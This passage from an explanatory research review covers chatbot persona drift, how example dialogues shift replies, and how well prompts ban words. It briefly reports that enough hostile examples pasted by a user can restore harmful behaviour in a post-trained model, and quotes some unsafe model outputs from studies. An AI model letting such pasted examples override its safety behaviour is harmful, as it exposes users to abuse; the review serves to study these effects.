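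OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to recognise distress better and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* notes that a message can look harmless alone but form part of a dangerous pattern. A chatbot could miss that pattern without having drifted.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported results from its own tests of giving ChatGPT short summaries of the safety-relevant context. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. These results are encouraging, but we can't calculate the failure rate from them without knowing the starting rate. For example, if safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, a relative gain of 50%, one response in ten would still be unsafe.

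### Different measurements with one name

These findings can't all be ranked from mild to severe because the researchers measured different things. The table includes the experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues in which two copies of Llama 2 talked to each other, each with its own instructions.

| Study | What changes when a chatbot drifts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Its internal activity moves away from the assistant end of an axis | The model's default behaviour |
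| Ding and colleagues | A judge gives its answers a lower score for assistant-like style | The same model after filler text |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | It follows its system prompt less well | Its compliance in earlier rounds |
| Luo and Laban | Its answers to repeated questions change in meaning | Its answers before the conversation |
| Ko and Geiping | Its replies move towards an endpoint typical of a particular model | The endpoints of other models |

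The units have no common conversion. The judge's scale runs from 0 to 3. Each open model has an axis of its own, so even a position in Llama and a position in Qwen aren't directly comparable. Luo and Laban calculate

drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer to the same question at turn t, and E converts an answer into an embedding. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, so identical answers give a drift of 0. The measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If a simulated client arrives anxious and good advice calms it down, its answers about its emotions will change, and the drift score will rise.

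The measures can give opposite results. Suppose a designer wants a sleep coach who talks like a pirate, and after ten turns the chatbot sounds like an ordinary assistant again. That would be a serious failure on a test of whether it follows its system prompt. But the chatbot would probably have moved closer to the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis, which they treat as the safer direction.

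Two studies got different results for Qwen 3 32B. In Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, the model's activity stayed within the assistant's usual range. In Ding and colleagues' test, its answers became less assistant-like after all 57 sessions, with an average gap of 0.47. Ding and colleagues' sessions were much longer and their questions were about the model itself, which may explain some of the difference.

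But Ding and colleagues also pushed Qwen's activity back towards the assistant end of the axis after a coding session. Its position recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24. They changed only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had found that their own method needed several layers at once to have a useful effect. The result is therefore weak evidence against the axis as a cause of behaviour, and better evidence that a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

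For someone designing a chatbot for a particular role, compliance with the system prompt is usually the most relevant measure. If the prompt tells a sleep coach to ask one short question per reply, a simple test would check how many of its replies at turn 20 still do so. Harm would need a separate check, because the coach can follow that instruction while encouraging someone to stop seeing their friends.

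## How do example dialogues change a chatbot's replies, and by how much?

Example dialogues make a chatbot's replies more like those in the examples, especially in style and attitude. On a base model the effect can be large. In one experiment, ten well-chosen examples nearly halved the share of unsafe replies to hostile messages. But the gains level off after 10 to 30 examples, and they mostly disappear by the second turn of a conversation if the examples are only one turn long. Examples can also teach a model things the designer didn't intend. Current assistants are already polite without examples, so they probably gain less.

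### Examples as evidence

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its context, without changes to its weights. A common explanation is that the examples are evidence about which kind of text the model is continuing. "I slept until noon again" could come from a chat with a gentle coach, a quarrel between flatmates or a comedy script, and the likely reply is different in each. A sample exchange with a gentle coach makes the coaching chat more probable.

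*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt to pre-training. Most documents keep to one subject and style throughout, so a model must infer these from the early part to predict the rest well. The same skill lets it infer what a set of examples has in common. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text with this consistency, and in-context learning appeared although they had not trained for it directly.

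The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The prior odds are the odds that the text is of the wanted kind before any examples, and the posterior odds are the odds after them. Each r is how many times more likely the corresponding example is to appear in the wanted kind of text than in any other kind.

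Suppose the odds that a conversation involves a gentle coach start at 1 to 99, and each example is three times as likely in such a conversation as in others. After four examples, the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 45%. After six, they are 729 to 99, or 88%. After ten, the probability is 99.8%, and it never reaches 100%, however many examples are added. The first example adds only 2 percentage points but the fifth adds 26, so a designer who tries one example and sees no difference shouldn't conclude that examples don't work.

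A bland example, such as a coach answering a polite question politely, has an r close to 1 because almost anyone would reply that way. A coach who stays kind after an insult is much rarer in other text, so on this account one exchange with a difficult user should have as much effect as several easy ones.

Even when examples make the kind of text nearly certain, the chatbot's replies can still vary. Suppose a gentle coach writes something unkind in 0.5% of replies and other speakers do so in 10%. If six examples raise the probability that the chatbot writes as the coach from about 1% to about 88%, the overall risk of an unkind reply falls from 9.9% to 1.6%. More examples of the same sort can't bring it below the coach's own rate of 0.5%. This is one reason examples control general tone better than particular words.

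### How well the evidence model fits

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the formula on post-trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked the model whether it would say various statements. Before each question, they placed up to 128 sample exchanges in which the assistant answered like, for example, a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. Post-training makes such answers unlikely, so the prior odds were low.

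As the number of examples grew, the probability of an answer that fitted the persona followed an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then steep, then flat. But later examples counted for less than earlier ones. The researchers therefore used

log(posterior odds) = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the logarithm of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly additional examples lose value. If α is 0, every example counts in full, as in the coach calculation. The table shows what happens to the coach if α is instead 0.5, a value chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

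| Examples | Probability of a gentle coach, α = 0 | Probability of a gentle coach, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 45% | 8% |
| 6 | 88% | 13% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 45% |
| 36 | over 99.9% | 88% |

Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from each persona, much as Lu and colleagues did with their assistant axis. When they pushed towards a persona, the model needed fewer examples to adopt it, as if the prior odds had improved. With both the examples and the push included, the formula's predictions for settings left out of the fitting correlated with the model's real answers at 0.98.

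The fit is impressive, but the task was to answer yes or no, and the formula has four adjustable numbers. It also describes averages over many questions better than single answers. None of the models reasons before answering, so a reasoning model's curve might look different.

An S-shaped curve can also arise without Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used small models trained on artificial text to compare a formula derived from the rule with three that weren't. All four fitted whole curves about equally well. The Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an average error of about 5%, compared with 6% for the next best.

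Arora and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made the model slower to learn that behaviour from examples. Enough hostile examples can therefore bring the behaviour back, whether they come from a designer or from a user who pastes them into a message.

Coin flips make a cleaner test because the right answer is known exactly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models with up to a few billion weights a list of flips and measured the probability each model assigned to heads on the next one. With no flips in the prompt, all the models favoured heads. Telling a base model in words that the coin was biased made almost no difference, and it still gave heads a probability of around 60% to 80%. The statement had more effect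 on post-trained models, particularly when the coin always landed the same way.

Showing the models actual flips worked much better than stating the coin's bias. As few as three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, although even 100 did not make them match it. This fits the common advice to show a model what you want as well as describe it. But a coin's bias is unusually hard to follow from a description, and we can't infer much from 2024 models about how well a current assistant follows instructions.

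The researchers then switched coins halfway through, from one that landed heads 75% of the time to one that landed heads 25% of the time. The models adjusted faster than they would have if all 100 flips had counted equally. A better description of their behaviour is that each new flip multiplies the weight of every earlier flip by a number slightly below 1. If that number were 0.95, a flip from 50 steps ago would count about 8% as much as the latest.

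Example dialogues come at the top of the context, so they are the oldest evidence in it. If old conversation loses weight in a model as old coin flips do, the examples will lose influence as the chat grows, even if nothing in the chat contradicts them. That would help explain conversational drift. Gupta and colleagues also found that the amount of attention had little effect on the updating, which counts slightly against fading attention as the main cause of drift. Both points extrapolate far from a result about coin flips.

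*BayesBench* (2026) used a similar test, with 100 flips and coins of three different biases. The correct estimate for someone with no initial opinion about the coin is

(heads + 1) / (flips + 2)

so seven heads in ten flips should give 67%. The models usually moved in the right direction. Smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones frequently became too confident, with predictions near 0 or 1 when the evidence was nowhere near that strong. If large models overreact to dialogues in the same way, three examples that happen to end with a question could produce a coach that ends every reply with one.

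*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) raises the most serious objection to the evidence model. Its example is a headache trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule can invent results for the missing patients one by one, but this shouldn't change the forecast on average, because invented results contain no new information. Falck and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The predictions held steady over short stretches but drifted over longer ones. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

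They are right that the models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but Gupta and colleagues claim only that the models' predictions behave roughly as the rule would suggest. The failure still matters to chatbot designers. If a model's predictions shift because of text it has made up, then the chatbot's own replies can act as additional examples that nobody chose. This would fit the finding that replacing a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" often improved its final answer.

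### Fewer toxic replies from base models

In their 2021 paper on Gopher, Rae and colleagues gave toxic openings to models ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, with and without a dialogue prompt containing examples. Larger models wrote more toxic continuations without the prompt, but with it, toxicity didn't rise with size and if anything fell slightly. They suggest that larger models may make better use of the prompt.

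The result is encouraging because bigger models are generally better at imitating whatever they are given, including abuse. But the prompt described the assistant as well as giving example dialogues, so the comparison doesn't show how much the dialogues contributed. The result is also an older one, from base models.

In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) tested examples from a collection of 42,000 conversations in which one person says something offensive or dangerous and the other answers considerately. For each new message, their software placed up to ten of these conversations before it in the prompt, chosen at random, by shared words, or by closeness in meaning.

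The main model was OPT-6.7B, a base model from Meta with 6.7 billion weights. Without examples in its prompt, it gave safe replies 62.86% of the time on ProsocialDialog, the dataset that supplied the examples, and 57.79% of the time on DiaSafety, a separate set of messages written to provoke unsafe replies. A classifier that took the conversation into account judged whether each reply was safe. On ProsocialDialog, the share of safe replies rose with the number of examples for all model sizes and all three ways of choosing the examples. The table gives the results for DiaSafety, the harder test.

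| Method | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| No examples | 57.8% |
| An instruction to be helpful and harmless | 62.1% |
| A relevant social rule, such as one against insulting people | 64.3% |
| Ten random examples | 68.3% |
| Ten examples with similar words | 71.2% |
| Ten examples with similar meaning | 77.6% |
| Further training on safe replies | 74.2% |
| Director, which lowers the probability of toxic words during writing | 79.8% |

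Ten random examples removed about a quarter of the unsafe replies, and ten examples similar to the conversation removed almost half. An example about sexism apparently improves a reply to a sexist remark more than an example about shoplifting does. The usual system prompt contains the same examples whatever the user writes, so the designer has to either guess which awkward situations will come up or have software pick new examples for each message.

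When Meade and colleagues cut the collection from 42,000 conversations to ten, the examples still made replies substantially safer. The order of the examples made little difference. Examples of someone responding well to an offensive remark helped more than examples of ordinary, friendly conversation, which fits the idea that a difficult exchange is stronger evidence than an easy one.

Director did slightly better on safety than the model guided by similar examples, but it requires training and its replies were less relevant. On one automatic measure, 72% of its replies were relevant, compared with 87% for the model with examples. Director's model answered the claim that "The Chinese will cheat at anything" with only "Your opinion is quite wrong." The model with examples replied that the Chinese are not all cheaters and told the user to stop being so negative about them.

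People also compared replies from a larger OPT model (30 billion weights) with and without ten similar examples. They could call a tie, so the shares in the table don't add up to 100%.

| Better reply | ProsocialDialog: with examples | ProsocialDialog: without | DiaSafety: with examples | DiaSafety: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More considerate | 71% | 9% | 57% | 14% |
| More coherent | 54% | 14% | 50% | 17% |
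| More engaging | 35% | 46% | 54% | 27% |

Meade and colleagues conclude that the examples made replies safer without making them less engaging or coherent. That is too generous for ProsocialDialog, where raters more often found replies engaging when the prompt had no examples. However, the raters barely agreed with each other about engagement, with an agreement score of 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

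Replies also became more alike. A measure of overlap between a model's replies rose from 5.6 to 12.3 on ProsocialDialog, and the average reply became 38% longer. The ten example conversations, in which someone responds to a bad remark with mild disapproval, seem to make the model respond that way very often. A user would notice the repetition far more over twenty turns than a rater who sees one reply at a time.

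The rates from these experiments are out of date, because a model that gives unsafe replies to four in ten hostile messages is very different from a 2026 assistant. The conversations were also at most two turns long. But the researchers saw similar trends with Vicuna, an early assistant trained on ChatGPT conversations, so the effect wasn't confined to base models.

The evidence model is one reason to expect smaller gains from examples now. If the odds of a considerate reply are already 99 to 1, an example that triples them raises the probability from 99% to 99.7%. Examples should help more with things an assistant can do but rarely does unprompted, such as replying with only one short question.

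### What a model picks up from an example

The question, the answer and the connection between them don't all matter equally in an example dialogue. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that models did almost as well at classification and multiple-choice tasks when the answers in the examples were random as when they were correct. Apparently the models could already do the tasks, and the examples showed them what sort of question to expect and what form the answer should take.

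Chatbot replies are more sensitive to changes in the examples. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) gave base models three example questions and answers from an existing prompt called URIAL, then varied the examples. The table shows scores for first replies on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10.

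| What the prompt contained | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer under the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct questions and answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

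Example answers without their questions worked almost as well as complete examples, so most of the improvement came from showing these models what a good answer looks like. But mismatched examples, in which the assistant's answers ignored the questions, were worse than no examples, because the models continued the same pattern. With six mismatched examples, Llama's score fell to 2.13.

This seems to conflict with a result from Meade and colleagues, who swapped the safe replies among their examples and found that it did no harm. The difference is probably that their replies were interchangeable. "You shouldn't talk about people like that" is a reasonable answer to many different insults, whereas a recipe doesn't answer a question about tax. After the swap, each offensive remark was still followed by a considerate response.

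The example dialogues for a sleep coach chatbot should therefore show the coach speaking in the manner the designer wants, with each reply clearly responding to the user's last message. If the designer copies the same warm reply under several user messages, the model could learn both to be warm and to give replies that have little to do with what the user wrote.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, compared examples with the other parts of a prompt. They took base versions of Llama 2 in three sizes and removed the examples, the system prompt, or the formatting that separates the speakers. GPT-4o graded the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. These are the average grades:

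| Prompt | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| System prompt and formatting | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Examples only | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| All three | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

The smallest model with examples did better than the largest with instructions alone. Once a prompt had examples, instructions added little to the average, but they made the smallest model safer. Adding the system prompt raised its safety grade from 4.17 to 5.00, while its helpfulness fell slightly, from 4.36 to 4.25. The largest model already scored 4.99 for safety without the system prompt. Instructions are therefore still useful alongside good examples, because they cover cases the examples don't.

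These results all come from base models, which need examples partly to establish that they should answer questions at all. Post-training has already taught assistants to do this, so examples in their prompts have less to add. The table therefore doesn't show that examples matter more than instructions in a commercial product.

Even for base models, good scores depend partly on the sampling settings. Zhao and colleagues found that when they always took the most likely token and penalised repetition, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with the three URIAL examples. At higher temperatures the base model did much worse without examples, so a comparison at those settings would have made the examples look more effective.

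### More examples and later turns

Adding good examples improves a chatbot's replies, but only up to a certain number. Zhao and colleagues drew examples from a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers, and the score for the first reply rose as they increased the number of examples from 3 to 10 and then 20. The score stopped improving beyond about 30 examples, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with more than 100. Examples from a lower-quality set gave clearly worse results, however many the researchers used.

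A few carefully chosen examples can work about as well as a larger number of random ones. The researchers tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and kept the best. It raised Llama's score from 6.95 to 7.61, roughly matching the best results with more random examples. A fifth and sixth, chosen in the same way, added only another 0.20. The researchers selected the examples using the test's own questions, which inflates the result, and the gains were less consistent on a different test.

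The larger weakness appears when the user sends a second message. MT-Bench asks a follow-up question after the first reply and scores the two replies separately. The table compares base models given three URIAL examples with post-trained versions of the same models.

| Model | Examples: first reply | Examples: second reply | Post-trained: first reply | Post-trained: second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
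| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 8.06 | 7.21 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

GPT-4's base version scored 1 point lower than the post-trained version on the first reply and 4 points lower on the second. Adding more examples lowered the base version's second-reply score until it was below its score with no examples.

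The URIAL examples each contain one question and one answer, so even a prompt with thirty of them doesn't show the assistant handling a follow-up. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this makes second replies worse, and they tested the idea by extending the three examples to two turns each. Llama 3.1 8B's score for the second reply rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and then to 6.71 when they added three more two-turn examples under a separate heading. Mistral improved too, though less, and six extra examples did no better than three.

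An example dialogue for a sleep coach should run for several turns and include one where the coach is likely to go wrong. The improved score of 6.71 is still about a point below the 7.73 of Llama's post-trained version. We also can't infer from a gain on the second reply how good the replies will be by the twentieth.

Post-trained models have an unfair advantage in this comparison because their developers used far more data, so Zhao and colleagues also trained base models on the same few examples that they put in the prompt. On the first reply, the two methods did almost equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples, and prompting did better for Llama with 3 to 30. On the second reply, training did clearly better for both models, even though the examples had only one turn. Training seems to have taught the models a way of answering that carried over to the second reply, whereas prompting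 seems to have taught them to continue a particular pattern.

Huang and colleagues found the same weakness with Llama 2. The post-trained version with 7 billion weights scored 4.88 on the second reply, close to the 4.91 of a base model ten times its size with the best prompt. They also tested the models on instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. With the standard URIAL prompt, the smallest base model's score fell from 26.5 to 20.6, and the middle one's from 30.0 to 25.0. The largest stayed at about 31, and the post-trained versions scored 41.5 to 45.5.

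The examples may have made the smaller models copy the length and layout of the sample answers even when the user asked for something else. This gives designers a reason to check that the examples follow the instructions above them. If the system prompt asks for one short question per reply but the sample coach writes two paragraphs, the coin experiments suggest that the model may well follow the examples, at least if it is a base model.

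Examples sometimes work better than training. On a test of factual questions, the middle-sized Llama 2 scored 30.2 with examples and 21.8 after post-training. Huang and colleagues think the prompt lets a base model use more of what it learned in pre-training. A prompt is also much easier to change than a model's weights, which is a good reason to try examples before paying for training.

### Lessons the designer did not intend

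An example dialogue can influence a chatbot's replies in ways its designer didn't intend. Perez and colleagues found a possible case of this when they looked for group bias in Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. They used a language model to write questions with a blank for the name of a group, filled it in with many different groups, and compared how offensive the replies were. The chatbot's replies were less favourable about majority groups, which the researchers attribute to its prompt.

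That prompt contains no instruction to treat any group more harshly. But in Gopher's training text, people who sound as polite and inclusive as the prompt's assistant may also tend to criticise majority groups. The prompt would then lead Gopher to imitate both habits, much as a model given a real person's persona also adopts that person's opinions. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require asking Gopher the same questions with a different prompt.

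Meade and colleagues' examples could also make Vicuna criticize a user who had done nothing wrong. When a user said they wanted some distance from a friend who always wanted to meet, the model without examples asked whether the user was afraid of developing feelings for her. With ten examples, it told the user that it was "not healthy to cut people off". In nearly all the examples, the first speaker had done something wrong.

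The examples could even make a reply ruder. When a user wrote only a short insult, OPT-6.7B with ten examples told them to admit that they were "not very good at anything". The model objected to bad behaviour, but without the kindness the examples were meant to teach. When someone wrote about wanting to die, the same model gave a reason to live and then said that it felt like a burden itself, as if it had mixed up the two speakers.

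A sleep coach chatbot whose examples all feature a user in despair could similarly treat a simple question about curtains as a crisis. Including a few ordinary exchanges would make this less likely, because they would show that the coach doesn't respond to every message that way.

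## Can a prompt make a chatbot use or avoid a particular phrase?

A prompt can usually get a chatbot to use a phrase if the conversation shows where the phrase belongs, but getting it to avoid one is harder. Telling a model not to use a word generally makes the word much rarer, but this works worst when that word is the most natural one to write. Example dialogues probably help, though the best measurements of banned words come from prompts with only instructions.

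### Early attempts to design by prompt

In *Herding AI Cats* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wei and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to act as a cooking chatbot with the manner of Carla Lalli, who gives cooking instructions in the Bon Appétit series *Back-to-Back Chef*. A prompt for one specific behaviour often worked, but its effect depended heavily on its exact wording and its position in the whole prompt. Prompts also didn't always combine as the team expected, so a designer who adds a line about one phrase has to test the rest of the chatbot's behaviour again. The team ended up with highly prescriptive prompts, which gave up much of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

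They also found it very hard to get GPT-3 to say "I don't know" when it couldn't answer a question. One example dialogue is enough to show the phrase, so the difficulty is probably in showing when to use it. A greeting belongs at the start of a conversation, which a model can identify from the text, but nothing in the wording of a question about an obscure cheese marks it as one the model can't answer. From an example in which the chatbot says "I don't know" to a question about cheese, a model could learn to give that reply to questions about all cheeses, or to every question, including those it could answer well.

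Newer models can say "I don't know" at least sometimes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don’t know'* describes a GPT-5 reply from August 2025: "I don't know – and I can't reliably find out." One reply doesn't show how often GPT-5 admits ignorance when it should.

Formatting instructions also failed in early tests of ChatGPT. *Developing Effective Educational Chatbots with ChatGPT prompts* (2023) describes attempts to make a tutor for social media literacy. The prompts specified a conversational style without long bullet points or essays, but ChatGPT often wrote them anyway. When told to hold a conversation with questions, it would explain the topic at length or ask far too many questions at once. Surprisingly often, it also wrote the student's side of the conversation.

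Spelling mistakes and small changes to those prompts generally made little difference, but the researchers still list the unpredictable effect of small variations as a problem. Even a new line at the end of a prompt could affect the conversation. These results come from early models, and current assistants probably follow such instructions better.

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched designers who weren't AI experts use BotDesigner, a tool for building a chatbot entirely from prompts. The designers expected the model to take instructions the way a person would, and found it hard to stop expecting this. They also drew general conclusions from a single good or bad reply.

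Both habits are risky for someone who wants to ban a phrase. A new colleague who is told once never to call a client lazy will normally remember without being tested, but a chatbot might still use the word in, say, 5% of its replies to a certain kind of message. A designer who tries one such message would then have a 95% chance of seeing a clean reply, and a 36% chance of seeing 20 clean replies in a row. It takes about 300 clean replies in a row to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1%.

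### Showing a phrase and showing its absence

Suppose a designer wants a sleep-coaching chatbot to greet people with "Thanks for checking in". The prompt can include an example dialogue that uses those exact words after the kind of message that should trigger them, so the model only has to continue the pattern.

No example can show that the word "lazy" will never appear in future replies, and an example without the word looks like most other text. Treating examples as evidence about the kind of text the model is continuing gives a rough estimate of how much such an example helps. Suppose an ordinary coach uses "lazy" in 2% of replies, and the coach the designer wants never does. The wanted coach is only 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times as likely as the ordinary one to write a reply without the word. Ten such replies multiply the odds in favor of the wanted coach by 1.22, which would raise an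 even chance to 55%.

If the coach we want says "Thanks for checking in" in half of its opening replies, and other coaches say it in one in a thousand, a single example containing the phrase multiplies the odds of getting that coach rather than another by 500.

Examples give stronger evidence that a word is banned if they show a moment when the word was likely. If the user in the example has slept through a third alarm, an ordinary coach might use "lazy" 30% of the time. Each reply without the word then multiplies the odds that the coach in the examples avoids it by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Ten such replies multiply the odds by about 35, which would raise a 50% chance to 97%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation counts every example in full, which real models don't do, but it is consistent with Meade and colleagues' result that examples of difficult exchanges help more than friendly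 ones.

Getting a chatbot to use a phrase is also easier than getting it to avoid one, because occasional failures matter less. A designer will be pleased if the greeting appears in 99% of conversations, but a chatbot that avoids an insult in 99% of its replies still uses it in about one reply in every 100.

When a prompt is meant to make a chatbot use a particular phrase, the usual problem is overuse. If the coach says "Thanks for checking in" at every turn of the example dialogues, the chatbot may well do the same with real users, and its own earlier replies then reinforce the habit. An example dialogue of several turns can show the model when to use the phrase by including it once and then continuing without it.

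An instruction to avoid a phrase normally has to include that phrase. The phrase is then in the context before every reply, which could make the model more likely to use it.

### Forbidding the obvious answer

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained open model with 7 billion weights, uses a single word it has been told to avoid. Rana collected 2,500 prompts that each point to one word, such as "spill the" (beans) or "a hammer is used to drive in" (nails). The set had 500 each of idioms, facts, common-sense statements, creative descriptions, and surreal or counterfactual sentences. To exclude ambiguous prompts, Rana had another language model answer each one without seeing the intended word, and kept only those where its best answer matched.

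Qwen had to answer every prompt with exactly one word. In one of two conditions, the prompt also told the model not to use the intended word anywhere in its answer. Rana first calculated P₀, the probability that the model would give that word without this ban, as a measure of how natural the word is for the model. Rana then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted how many contained the word.

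A simple formula describes the results:

p(forbidden word) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For P₀ = 0.1, the number in brackets is −2.67 and the probability is about 6%. For P₀ = 0.95, the number is −0.33 and the probability is about 42%. The table compares the formula's predictions with what the model did.

| Probability of the word without a ban (P₀) | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word | Formula, at the middle of the range |
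|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% | 39% |

The formula fits these averages fairly well, but it predicts individual prompts poorly because prompts with the same P₀ had very different failure rates.

The ban greatly reduced the probability of the most natural words, which the model would otherwise have given about nine times in ten. For the least natural words, it had almost no effect on average. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's answer contained the forbidden word when the software always took the most likely token, and as a success otherwise. Among prompts with a P₀ below 0.2, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 2 percentage points in the 942 successes but raised it by 41 points in the 62 failures, so the changes roughly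 cancel out.

One possible reason for those large rises is that the ban reveals the answer. Some of the prompts are strange sentences with a gap, and the word that fits best isn't obvious. An instruction not to use "where" mentions a word that fits the gap perfectly.

If Rana's formula applied to a sleep coach chatbot, banning an unlikely insult by name would do little good. If "lazy" had a 10% chance of following "you're just", the ban would reduce that to about 6%. But a ban could work much better in a chatbot, because it isn't answering a puzzle with one right answer and can finish the sentence in many other ways. A long reply, however, gives the word more chances to appear.

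### Suppression in the last layers

Rana also looked for the point in the network where a ban takes effect. Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, each of which modifies the output of the one before. A technique called the logit lens estimates which word the model would produce if it stopped after a given layer.

The forbidden word's probability stayed close to zero up to layer 21, with or without a ban in the prompt, and then rose. For the most natural words (a P₀ of 0.8 or more), the probability peaked at around layer 25 when the model obeyed the ban, then fell to 0.22. When the model used the word anyway, the probability kept rising and reached 0.86. Without the ban, the final probabilities for these two groups were 0.93 and 0.94, so the model's underlying preference for the word was almost the same in both.

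Part of the gap between 0.22 and 0.86 follows from how Rana defined the two groups, since a prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word is the most likely output. But the definition doesn't explain why the word's probability in the successful cases rose first and fell only near the end.

Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which processes the information its attention heads gather. In the last layer, this network raised the forbidden word's score by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. Attention lowered it by only 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. The scores are logarithmic, so a difference of 2.8 multiplies a word's odds by about 16 if the scores of all other words stay the same.

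To test whether activity in these layers causes the outcome, Rana copied the activity at one layer from a run without the ban into a run with the ban. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 1 percentage point. In successful cases, copying layer 24 or 25 raised it by 2 to 7 points, and copying layer 27 raised it by 38.

The result for layer 27 was bound to be large, because copying the final layer's activity reproduces the answer the model would have given without a ban. The result for layer 25 is more informative, because only layers 26 and 27 could still apply the ban after that copying, and they suppressed the word almost as well as before. Most of the suppression therefore seems to happen in the last two layers, after the model has developed a strong preference for the word.

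When the model used the forbidden word despite the ban, copying in activity from the run without a ban made the word *less* likely, by up to 15 points at layer 24. So, on average, the ban had changed the model's activity in those layers in a way that made the word more likely.

### When naming the word makes it likelier

Telling a model not to use a word can make the word more likely, just as telling a person not to think about an elephant can make them think of one. This is a popular explanation for failed bans, but Rana's results support it for only a minority of failures, and most have another cause. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27.2% of the 624 failures and in 12.8% of the 1,876 successes. From these figures, the ban failed for about 41% of the prompts where it had raised the probability and for about 22% of the others.

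In 39.9% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but the model still used the word. In the remaining 32.9%, the probability fell by 10 points or less, or stayed the same. Stronger suppression would have prevented these failures. The probability typically rose only in failures with unlikely words, and such failures were rare.

The amount of attention the model gave to the forbidden word didn't explain the failures. When it produced the answer, the model gave more attention to the word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it also did so in 93% of successes, so the 90% figure isn't good evidence for the elephant theory. The first version of Rana's paper didn't make this comparison. It also contained several technical errors, and Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version.

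All of this comes from one researcher's work on one fairly small model. Suppression could work differently in a large assistant, especially one that reasons before answering.

### Forbidden words with other ways out

A chatbot can usually avoid a word by saying something else, but Rana's one-word puzzles left little room for that. The party game Taboo is a fairer test. A player describes a target word so that others can guess it, without using any of five related words on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian cards to two post-trained open models, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without reasoning.

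The prompt listed the forbidden words, ruled out any word with the same root, and asked for a description of up to 30 words. The researchers compared this ban with two ways of blocking the words in software while the model was writing. The table shows the share of descriptions that obeyed the rules of the game by avoiding the forbidden words, their close relatives, and the target word.

| Method | Gemma 3 | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
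|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
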